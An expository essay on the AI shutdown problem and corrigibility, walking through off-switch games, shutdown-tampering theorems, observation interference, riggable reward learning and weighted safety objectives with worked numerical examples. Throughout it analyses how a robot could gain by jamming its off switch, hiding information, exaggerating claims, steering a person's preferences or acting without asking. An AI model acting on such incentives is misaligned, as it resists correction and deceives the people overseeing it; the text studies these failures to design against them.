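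Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, being switched off first is worth 0, and the bonus is 100. If the human orders a shutdown, obeying is worth 100 and blocking it is worth 10, so the robot obeys. If she never gives the order, finishing is worth 110, so a robot that could talk her out of giving it would gain 10. The robot in the paper's game can't do this, because her command is fixed before it moves.

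In the basic off-switch game, the robot cannot influence the human's decision, because it decides only whether to ask her. A real robot also chooses which plan to propose and what to say about it, and it may be able to alter what she sees or wants.

### When does an agent gain from tampering with the button?

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines a "shutdown-influencing state" as one in which an agent can make a press of the shutdown button less likely, make it more likely, or leave the button alone, and its choice affects nothing else. The paper's First Theorem is that an agent in such a state will make a press less likely if it prefers what happens when nobody presses, and more likely if it prefers what happens after a press. The theorem covers the familiar case of an agent with a fixed goal. It also covers agents that don't maximize expected utility, provided they meet some weaker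 conditions, such as thinking one step ahead and having no objection to tampering in itself.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. Suppose an agent lives either a short or a long life, discovers between 0 and 5 facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to either. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. This is an instance of his Second Theorem, which assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options.

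His Third Theorem implies that an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of tomorrow's 101.

The table compares the kitchen robot with a robot that has a fixed goal worth 2.8, to show what uncertainty changes. The kitchen robot is again 60% sure that a pot is worth 10 rather than −8 to a rational woman.

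| What the robot does | Chance of shutdown | Value with a fixed goal | Value if unsure of her wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jams the switch on half the mornings she would press it | 20% | 2.24 | 4.4 |
| Leaves the switch alone | 40% | 1.68 | 6 |
| Presses it itself on half the other mornings | 70% | 0.84 | 3 |

The uncertain robot does best to leave the switch alone, although it too values brewing at 2.8 on average. It isn't in a shutdown-influencing state, because its choice affects the average value of the coffee it brews as well as the chance of a press. That coffee is worth 10 if the robot leaves the switch alone and she doesn't press, but only 5.5 on average if it has jammed the switch on half the mornings.

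In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent can treat the request as evidence, as the robot in the off-switch game does, and may come to prefer being off. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to evading a request, an objection that violates one of Thornley's conditions. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something foul but drops it when told to.

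In Thorstad's model, the request comes before the agent can tamper with the button, but an agent might act earlier to stop anyone from making the request. The causal model in *Human Control* (2023) allows for this, since its AI system makes one decision that influences the human and another about whether to obey her. Thorstad acknowledges that his reply fails for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or don't care about them, but he thinks that people who expect such agents still have to argue for that expectation. Carey's robot with the sign error is confused in this way, since it treats an order to shut down as a mistake.

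Uncertainty removes the robot's motive to interfere with the switch only if a press is strong enough evidence that the woman doesn't want coffee. If she is noisily rational with a $\beta$ of 5, a robot that is more than about 85% sure she wants coffee would still expect the pot to be good after she pressed the switch, so it gains by jamming the switch.

### Choosing which plan to propose

A robot that never touches the switch still affects how often she uses it by choosing what to propose. Suppose it could offer toast, which is worth 3 to her every morning, instead of coffee. She would never stop the toast, but she would stop the coffee 40% of the time. If she is rational, proposing coffee is worth 6, so a robot that serves her would propose coffee despite the higher chance of being switched off, while a robot trying to avoid shutdown would make toast.

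The gain from the riskier plan depends on her catching the bad cases. If she errs about coffee at a rate $e$ in both directions, proposing it is worth $6 - 9.2e$, which falls below 3 once $e$ exceeds about 33%. Above that rate, a robot that knows $e$ will switch to toast because she can't judge the coffee well enough. A robot that chose plans for their chance of approval, as under the "corporate" rule that Benavoli and colleagues describe, would be dangerous because it would favour plans whose faults she can't see.

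### Choosing what to tell her

In their assistance game, Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human can't gain by misreporting her preferences, because the robot is trying to maximize her payoff. The same reasoning applies in the other direction if she is rational and believes what the robot tells her. A full and honest report lets her choose what is best for both of them, so a lie can only make her choice worse. (If the robot knows something it can't tell her, it may have a reason to bypass her, a case that Garber et al. analyse.)

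With a fallible human, however, the robot can have a reason to exaggerate. When the woman with a $\beta$ of 5 judges a pot worth 10 for herself, she approves it 88% of the time, so proposing it is worth 8.8. If she believes the robot's false claim that the pot is worth 20, she approves it 98% of the time, and the lie benefits her by raising the value to 9.8. But a robot that mistakes a pot worth −8 for one worth 10 has the same reason to exaggerate. If she believes it, she approves 98% of these pots, although she would have stopped 83% of them by her own judgement.

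Designers could try to train robots not to manipulate the decision, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this had worked. A robot trained not to block the button may have learned to avoid only that method and could still use misleading arguments, threats or a decoy button. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

### Interfering with what she sees

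*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if removing details or adding noise could turn the first into the second, but not the second into the first.

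An assistant that shares the human's reward often has a reason to reveal information to her. Suppose it installs software on a machine that isn't keeping logs, and the installation works half the time. The human can run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If she can read a log, she runs it only after a success, and the average rises to 0.5. The assistant therefore does best to turn logging on, even though the log may reveal its failure. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes if she also plays optimally.

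An assistant with private information may need to influence the human's choice. In one example, the human chooses from a list of versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it cannot message her. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

Each removal counts as interference, but the policy as a whole gives her information. If she knows the assistant's rule, she can work out which versions are compatible from a shortened list but not from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, judged as a whole, doesn't interfere. This extends the theorem that free information never hurts so that it covers two players with a shared goal. If the assistant can tell her which versions are compatible, it doesn't need to hide any.

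In a less benign example, the human picks a computer for a job, and the assistant will later have to pick one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, but neither machine on offer is. The assistant can make one look like a graphics machine and see whether she picks it. If she just picks the machine she likes best, the assistant's best response is to deceive her in this way. If she can tell it her preferences directly, it no longer needs to deceive her.

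Human error provides another reason to interfere. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with a $\beta$ of 1, her average payoffs are

$$\text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}\right) \approx 3.86.$$

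The manual lowers her payoff because she often chooses wrongly when she learns that little is at stake. The assistant therefore gives her the summary, although the gain is only 0.07.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw one of these numbers for every product, and the assistant saw the other for some of them. The assistant could hide products from the human, but then her information about those products went unused. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it had to hide to get the highest average payoff. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for her.

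In all these cases the human gains on average because the assistant has a correct model of her and the situation. An assistant that wrongly thought a competent person chose at random would also hide four of the five products, and she might not realise there was a decision to correct. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, but few users of a real system know its policy well enough to do this.

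### Steering what it learns

In the off-switch game, the robot can't change what it will learn on average. Chance fixes the human's wishes before anyone moves, so the robot's probability that she wants coffee will average 0.6 whether it watches, asks or does nothing. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when a robot pursues a goal while still learning what the goal is.

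A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and being a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother, since her answer leads to the higher reward. This holds even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 under either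 reward function, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child then asks her even though doing so is the worse choice whichever career is right.

A riggable agent may also avoid learning the correct reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid where money and a stethoscope each lay one step away, in opposite directions. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, either parent would have answered "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither parent counted half the reward for each career, so going straight for the money scored 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own calculation. Going straight for the stethoscope, the correct choice, would have earned 0.9. The agent learned not to ask and went for the money, which earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. A robot with a similar flaw would have a reason to avoid hearing an order to shut down.

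Keeping the average fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent gains by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from reversing its goal in this way.

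Whether the kitchen robot gains by influencing the woman's answer depends on how its designers define the goal. It gains by talking her into the easier drink if the goal is to make whatever she names at eight o'clock. But if the goal is to make the drink she wanted when she woke up, her answer is only evidence of what she wanted, and a robot that allows for its own influence on that answer gains nothing by changing it.

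Armstrong and colleagues propose a general fix: define the goal by what people would have said if the robot had never been turned on. The robot can still influence what people actually say, but it learns nothing by doing so about what they would have said. The drawback is that the robot is harder to correct later. They acknowledge that a process people can modify while the robot is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance.

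### Changing what she wants

The wish she woke up with is a fixed target only if her tastes stay the same. Suppose the woman dislikes coffee, so a pot is worth −8 to her, but ten mornings of drinking it would give her a taste for it and make every later pot worth 10. If the robot values each pot by her wishes at the time she drinks it, the first ten lose 80 and the next eight make up for the loss. The robot will therefore set out to change her tastes, and she will stop reaching for the switch. A robot that counts only her present wishes won't do this, because it sees every pot as a loss, but it will also refuse to make her coffee if she comes to like it on her own.

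*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem with reward functions that the AI system can change. It compares eight possible definitions of serving such a person. Each may permit undesirable influence or make the system too averse to risk to be practical. A robot that is uncertain about her wishes still has to decide which of them should count. It could ask her, but ten mornings of coffee may change her answer.

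## What if the robot knows things the human does not?

In the basic off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth to her, and the robot knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. But an assistant that offers to run some code has read it, and its user may not have. Garber et al. built a version of the game in which each player has only some of the facts. They found that the robot sometimes does best to bypass the human, even when she is perfectly rational and the two share the same payoff.

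### The partially observable off-switch game

The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world, $S$, which includes the facts as well as the human's preferences. The human sees an observation $O^H$ and the robot sees an observation $O^A$, each of which may reveal only part of the state. The moves are the same as in the original game. Both players receive a payoff of $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't. In the examples below, $u_o$ is always 0.

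The original game is the special case in which the human's observation determines the action's value and the robot's observation adds nothing. Garber et al. keep the other simplifications: there is one round, asking carries no penalty, the human is rational, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. They look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

### Deleting files

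Suppose a woman wants her assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
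|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff is therefore 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. She answers as before, and the average over the four combinations is

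$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

No other pair of policies does as well.

Asking her about legacy code is a bad idea because she would stop it on the system where it works and allow it on the system where it fails. As the lightning example showed, the incentive to defer, Δ, can be positive only if she is more likely to allow actions that are worth more to her. With legacy code the covariance is −1, and Δ is −1.5. She reasons correctly, but she can't distinguish this code from code that would crash her computer.

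### When one player can decide alone

Garber et al. call the robot's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the human's observation provides. In that case, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always defers. If the human's observation is the redundant one, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers.

In the first case, the robot can always defer to the human because its observation is at best a noisy version of hers. If it saw exactly what she sees, she could work out anything it could, so leaving every decision to her would lose nothing. Replacing that exact copy with a noisy one can't raise the best achievable payoff, and her decisions earn the same either way, so always deferring is still optimal.

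This extends the original off-switch theorem, because the human no longer has to know what the action is worth. If she has read half of a contract and the robot has read only the first page of that half, the robot can leave the decision to her. But the same result implies that a robot loses nothing by never asking if it knows everything relevant that she knows, including her preferences. *The Veto Variable* likewise argues that deference depends on who can learn what, as well as on how well calibrated the robot is.

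Between these extremes, the payoff depends on which player knows what. Suppose the human and the robot each see one of two coins, and acting pays 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Together they have seen both coins, but their best average payoff is 3/4. If instead the human learns only whether the coins differ and the robot learns nothing, they can average 1. Garber et al. prove that more information never hurts, and use a puzzle of this form to show that the theorem needs a definition of "more information" that excludes moving knowledge from one player to the other.

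### Telling the human more can make the robot ask less

A robot can defer less to a human who is better informed, as a variant of the file example shows. In this variant, the human's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A works on 1.0 and 2.0, and code B works on 1.1 and 2.0.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

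Suppose first that she can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, either code has a negative average value, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The robot does best to ask every time, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now show her the whole number. She still refuses on 1.0, but on 1.1 she approves, because the code is worth either −2 or 3 there. Those are the right answers for code B. For code A, both are wrong. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which gives

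$$\frac{(1 - 2 + 3) + (3 + 3)}{6} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

If the robot had kept asking every time, the average would have been 7/6. So half of the improvement comes from what she learned, and half comes from the robot no longer asking about code A. A designer who forbade the robot to act without asking would lose only the second half.

### A robot that knows less may also ask less

Limiting what the robot knows can backfire too. In another example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, although it may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. Her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

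| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the assistant can see whether there are few, some or many bugs. When there are few or some, it asks the programmer for approval, which a novice gives and an expert refuses. When there are many, the fix is good for either programmer, so the assistant goes ahead without asking. The assistant and programmer then get every good outcome and no bad one, for an average payoff of 11/6.

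Suppose the assistant can no longer distinguish "some" bugs from "many". Asking was useful in one of these cases but not the other. When either occurs, asking is now worth 1.75 on average and acting is worth 2, so the assistant acts. It asks only when there are few bugs, which is a third of the time instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

Garber et al. give the same explanation for both reversals. New information lets the players carry out the action in combinations of states that they couldn't single out before. They choose the best combination available, which may require the robot to ask more often or less often. These examples prove that reversals are possible but not that they are common, and the researchers ask how often they occur in the real world.

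### Questions as signals, and messages

Asking a question can convey information. In the first file example, the assistant asks only about modern code, so the woman can infer from being asked that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell her what it knows, it might not have to limit its questions this way.

Garber et al. test this by letting each player send one free message before the robot moves. If the robot has enough different messages to report anything it might have seen, always deferring is optimal. In the file example, the assistant tells her which code it has, she approves only if the code suits her system, and the average payoff rises to 2. If she can instead tell the assistant which system she has, it can decide alone, and the average is also 2. With full communication in both directions, the payoff is the same whether the human or the robot decides.

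Partial communication can make the robot defer less. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled and put in terms of code, there are three kinds of code that only the robot can tell apart and four kinds of computer that only the human can tell apart. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Her computer | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| X | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Y | −10 | −10 | 1 |
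| Z | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the robot always asks and the human approves only on computer Z, for an average payoff of 2.5. If the robot can send one of two messages, it can tell her whether the code is 1 or 2 and run code 3 without asking, since code 3 never does much harm. The average payoff rises to 3.25. With three messages, it can tell her which of the three codes it has, so it can go back to always asking. Garber et al. also show that if codes 1 and 2 are made rarer and their payoffs larger, the robot with two messages can be made to ask arbitrarily rarely.

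The example needs a small correction because the robot can also get 3.25 while always asking, if it uses one message for code 2 and the other for codes 1 and 3. Raising the payoff of code 3 on computer Y from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie in favour of not asking, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

Restricting what the human can say may have the same effect. In an example with 20 states, a robot defers in two-fifths of cases if it receives one yes-or-no message from the human, and in one-fifth if it receives none. But less deference in these games doesn't always mean that the robot bypasses the switch. Without the message, this robot switches itself off in the remaining four-fifths of cases, because a wrong guess would be worth −30.

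### A human who ignores the signal

The best pair of policies can be hard to find. Garber et al. prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given average payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The best pair may also require the human to work out what the robot's choice to ask implies. Garber et al. therefore consider a human who ignores this and decides from her own observation alone.

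The reversals don't go away. In the examples with three versions and with bugs, such a person gives exactly the same answers as before. What does go away is the guarantee that telling her more can't lower the payoff. Suppose she has one of three kinds of computer, the robot has code A or code B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
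| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether she has computer 3, she approves the code whenever she has a different computer, since it is then worth 1/4 on average. The robot asks her if it has code A and shuts itself down if it has code B, and they earn 1/2. If she knows exactly which computer she has, she refuses on computer 2, where the code is worth −1/2 on average. The robot then does best to ask every time, and they earn only 1/3. They could still earn 1/2 if the robot asked only with code A and she understood this when it asked.

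So the robot can have a reason to keep such a person less informed, as in the examples where it interferes with what she sees. Unlike in the earlier reversals, the extra information here makes the robot defer more and leaves her worse off.

### Why worry about behaviour that is best for the human?

Garber et al. give two reasons to care when an optimal policy has the robot bypass the human, even though optimal policies maximize her payoff by definition. First, it is useful to know when a machine has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not the shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff in the model may not capture everything she wants, because the usual mathematical forms for payoffs can't express some human preferences.

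The second reason is more serious, as a change to the first file example shows. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 destroys a backup, which is worth −10 to the woman. She knows about the danger, but the robot still has −1 in its table. If the robot always asked, she would refuse on both systems, and the average payoff would be 0. Instead, the robot runs legacy code without asking, so she has no chance to correct the mistake. Even if she answers its other questions perfectly, the average payoff is (3 − 10 + 5)/4 = −0.5.

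Always asking may still be the wrong rule. If the table is correct, always asking loses 3/4 on average. The designer has to weigh that loss against the chance that the table is wrong, and the robot can't do this for her because it would rely on the same table. Overman and Bayati consider the paper's finding directly relevant to overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers.

### Putting deference first

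In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has the robot maximize a weighted sum of five objectives rather than relying on its uncertainty to make it defer. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-weighted objective can justify a failure on a higher-weighted one.

| Weight | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
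| $\alpha_1$ | Deference | 1 for deferring, −1 for acting without asking or shutting itself down |
| $\alpha_2$ | Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the robot had done nothing, negative otherwise |
| $\alpha_3$ | Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| $\alpha_4$ | Low impact | 0 if a list of other measures stays where inaction would have left it, negative otherwise |
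| $\alpha_5$ | The task | The human's payoff, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The measures of impact can include whether anyone could still switch the robot off and whether its five objectives are unchanged.

To see how far apart the weights must be, compare the worst score the robot can get if it defers with the best score it can get if it doesn't. If it defers, its score is at least $\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - B\alpha_5$. If it acts or shuts itself down, its score is at most $-\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 + B\alpha_5$. Deferring is therefore always better if

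$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

In the file example, $B$ is 5. With weights of 50, 40, 30, 25 and 1, deferring scores at least −10 and anything else scores at most −15.

Two similar conditions protect truthfulness and low impact. According to Theorem 1, a robot with suitable weights in a one-round game always defers when it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and otherwise pursues the task. This holds regardless of how information is split between the players or how error-prone the human is, so none of the reversals can occur.

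In the file example without messages, this robot earns 1 rather than 7/4. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the robot send messages, and the average rises to 2 if it can truthfully name the code. Putting deference first therefore loses little value when the robot can explain what it knows, and more when it can't. The robot also has to ask about everything it does, like the household robot that needs permission to pick up a mug.

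The theorem has a short proof because deference is part of the robot's goal, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive deference from the goal of serving the human. The theorem adds an account of how large the weights must be. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible robot can still do harm on average, and that a robot can do good on average without being corrigible. To guarantee that the human benefits, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the robot off whenever, given what she knows, its action would be worse than having it off, and that having it off does no harm on average. The robot defers whether or not the human has good judgement, but she still needs good judgement for its deference to be useful.

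Other recent proposals also don't rely on uncertainty. Hudson describes a way to modify any goal so that a robot pursuing it accepts shutdown and correction. Benavoli and colleagues argue for "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. Nayebi uses weights to imitate such an ordering with ordinary numbers, which works only because every objective has a limited range.

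### How much error the guarantees tolerate

A real robot would have to learn its five objectives and would plan imperfectly. Theorem 2 allows for both problems in one round. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest gap between the learned total score and the true one, over every way the game could go, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the amount by which the robot's plan falls short of the best score. The chance that it acts without asking, shuts itself down, lies or has a harmful impact is then at most

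$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here the three $\Delta$s are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, not incentives to defer.

If the smallest impact penalty that matters is 0.5, the weights above give margins of 5, 25 and 2.5, and the sum in brackets is 0.64. To keep the chance of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the learned score must be within about 0.004 of the true score everywhere. The score can run from −150 to 85, so the allowed error is less than two parts in 100,000 of that range.

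The word "everywhere" matters more than the number because the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A learned objective could be accurate on nearly every example but badly wrong in one rare situation, and the theorem would not apply to a robot with that objective.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to any new agents the robot creates, which must inherit the same five objectives. Its conditions are much harder to meet. Each margin must be larger than

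$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The third margin can't exceed $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the other safety weights are larger. It follows that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. Such a robot cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one, while Overman and Bayati used a discount factor of 0.99 in one of their experiments.

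The bound on failure also contains the sum $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for a game of $T$ rounds. When $\gamma$ is below 1/9, this sum is more than 400 million for a ten-round game. A robot that gives so little weight to later rounds can behave badly in them while its overall plan still looks nearly perfect.

The theorem's other two parts are weak as well. One concerns the gradual loss of human control, measured on a meter from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds without any other failure, it guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing one half is at most about 99.9%. The other guarantees that the human benefits if the robot's errors are small enough, but it requires the task to be worth at least $B$ in every safe situation. Since $B$ is also the most the task can be worth, it must be worth exactly $B$ in all of them, and the permitted error is then zero. The case for the design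 over many rounds therefore rests on the idea of a strict ordering and not yet on a usable theorem, though none of this shows that a patient robot with these objectives would misbehave.

### Learning the objectives and checking the result

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested how to measure each objective in a language model. Deference would be the probability that the model stops generating text, truthfulness would be measured by checking the model's statements against retrieved facts, and the task score would be an ordinary reward learned from human feedback. Nayebi described the remaining work as the usual machine-learning problem of gathering enough data for the measures to generalize. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi no longer calls the framework "implementable" and cautions that the results are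 not a ready-made solution for current language models.

That caution is justified, because a model could score well on the proposed measure of deference without being deferential. It might stop promptly whenever a test calls for it, yet take an important step without asking in a situation the tests didn't cover. The ordering would then give priority to the wrong objective, and the large weight on that badly learned objective would make its errors harder for the other four to outweigh.

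Truthfulness has a similar gap, since a true statement can mislead. Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Only the task objective would discourage misleading statements whose harm is reversible.

An attacker might also overwrite the objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Given any program, one can build an agent that stops being corrigible if and only if that program halts. A program that could always detect this would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The result rules out a universal test with no time limit, but not a proof about a particular design.

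The paper claims that an auditor can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps without seeing its private code or data. The auditor needs an accurate description of both the agent and its environment, which is hard to supply for a machine in the open world. If she relies on sampling alone and sees no failure in 1,000 runs, she can be 95% confident only that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs.

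## What if there are several humans or several robots?

A rational human presses the off switch exactly when the robot's action is bad for her. If the robot also serves other people, her press is only a noisy signal of what is good for everyone, even though she has made no mistake.

### Who should hold the switch?

Suppose an action is worth 3 to each of two people with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, independently. The robot maximizes the sum of their utilities, so acting without asking has an expected value of 3. Each person knows only what the action is worth to her.

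| Who can stop the action | Chance that it goes ahead | Value of deferring | Average value of an action they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either person | 49% | 2.94 | 0.12 |
| One named person | 70% | 3.15 | −0.5 |
| Only both together | 91% | 3.36 | −4 |

The robot would bypass the switch that either person can press and accept the other two. With that switch, 82% of the stopped actions have only one objector, and obeying it loses slightly more overall than it saves. When only one named person can press, there is a 70% chance that the other person likes the action, which makes the total 1, so most of her presses block something good for the pair. The robot still does best to obey her, because the total is −4 in the remaining 30% of cases.

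With three such people, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring to one named person only 4.2, so the robot would bypass a switch it would have accepted in a group of two. A majority vote would stop exactly the bad actions and raise the value to 4.85. These results depend on people's interests differing. If the people in the group of two always liked and disliked the same actions, each of the three switches would be worth 4.2.

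### Whose utility counts?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that an AI system with several principals should maximize their aggregate preferences. This view doesn't specify how to combine those preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell begins with a loyal robot that serves only its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening, so the robot delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell doubts that laws could contain such a robot. If Harriet were liable for its thefts, the robot would steal without being detected, and it would also find many legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the supermarket.

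In a review titled *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them. But a loyal robot would also have little reason to let other people switch it off. In the two-person example, a stranger's press gives the robot no information about its owner's wishes, and deferring to the stranger would reduce the owner's expected utility from 1.5 to 1.05.

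An impartial robot might instead neglect its owner. Russell imagines one telling a hungry Harriet to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he suggests giving it some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to the price she paid. Hanson objects that favoring Harriet at all could again lead the robot to steal or cut in line for her.

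The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. Suppose that each person and the robot maximize expected utility, and that the robot is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone it serves is indifferent. The robot's score $W$ can then depend only on the list of people's utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of the two to each person, and the robot must score it as an average too. This forces the score to be a weighted sum, which, if shutdown counts as 0 for everyone, is

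$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_NU_N.$$

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight a robot should give each person's utility. A loyal robot satisfies the theorem's condition with a weight of 1 for its owner and 0 for everyone else. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should use equal weights.

Russell points out that the theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is 90% sure of rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90% sure of sun. Both are happy with a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell credits Critch, Desai and himself with the general result that each person's weight should change in proportion to how well that person's predictions turn out.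 If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, her weight becomes nine times his. If they are also the two people in the switch example, the robot now has a reason to bypass a switch that only Bob holds, because his loss of 2 counts for less than the 1.5 the robot expects Alice to gain.

To add utilities, the robot also needs a common scale. Russell notes that Alice would accept one pinprick for one lollipop whether she values them at −1 and 1 or at −1,000 and 1,000. Her pressing the switch likewise shows whether an action is bad for her but not how bad. If Bob's utilities were 30 and −20 rather than 3 and −2, he would press on the same occasions, but the robot should now ignore Alice's switch and obey his. Russell expects people's scales to differ by modest factors, and thinks a robot could start with a broad prior over those scales and learn more by observation. The robot would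 then have to be careful about people who exaggerate.

### Why people gain by misreporting

A robot's only principal has no reason to mislead it, but when there are two, either may gain by lying. Suppose the robot will make one pot for Alice and Bob. Alice values coffee at 0.6, tea at 0.4 and cocoa at 0, while Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The robot asks each of them to report three values that add up to 1, then makes the drink with the highest total. Either can exaggerate by reporting 1 for their favourite and 0 for the others. The table gives Alice's true payoff and then Bob's.

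| | Bob is honest | Bob exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Tea: 0.4, 0.4 | Cocoa: 0, 0.6 |
| Alice exaggerates | Coffee: 0.6, 0 | Coffee or cocoa at random: 0.3, 0.3 |

The two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by exaggerating no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

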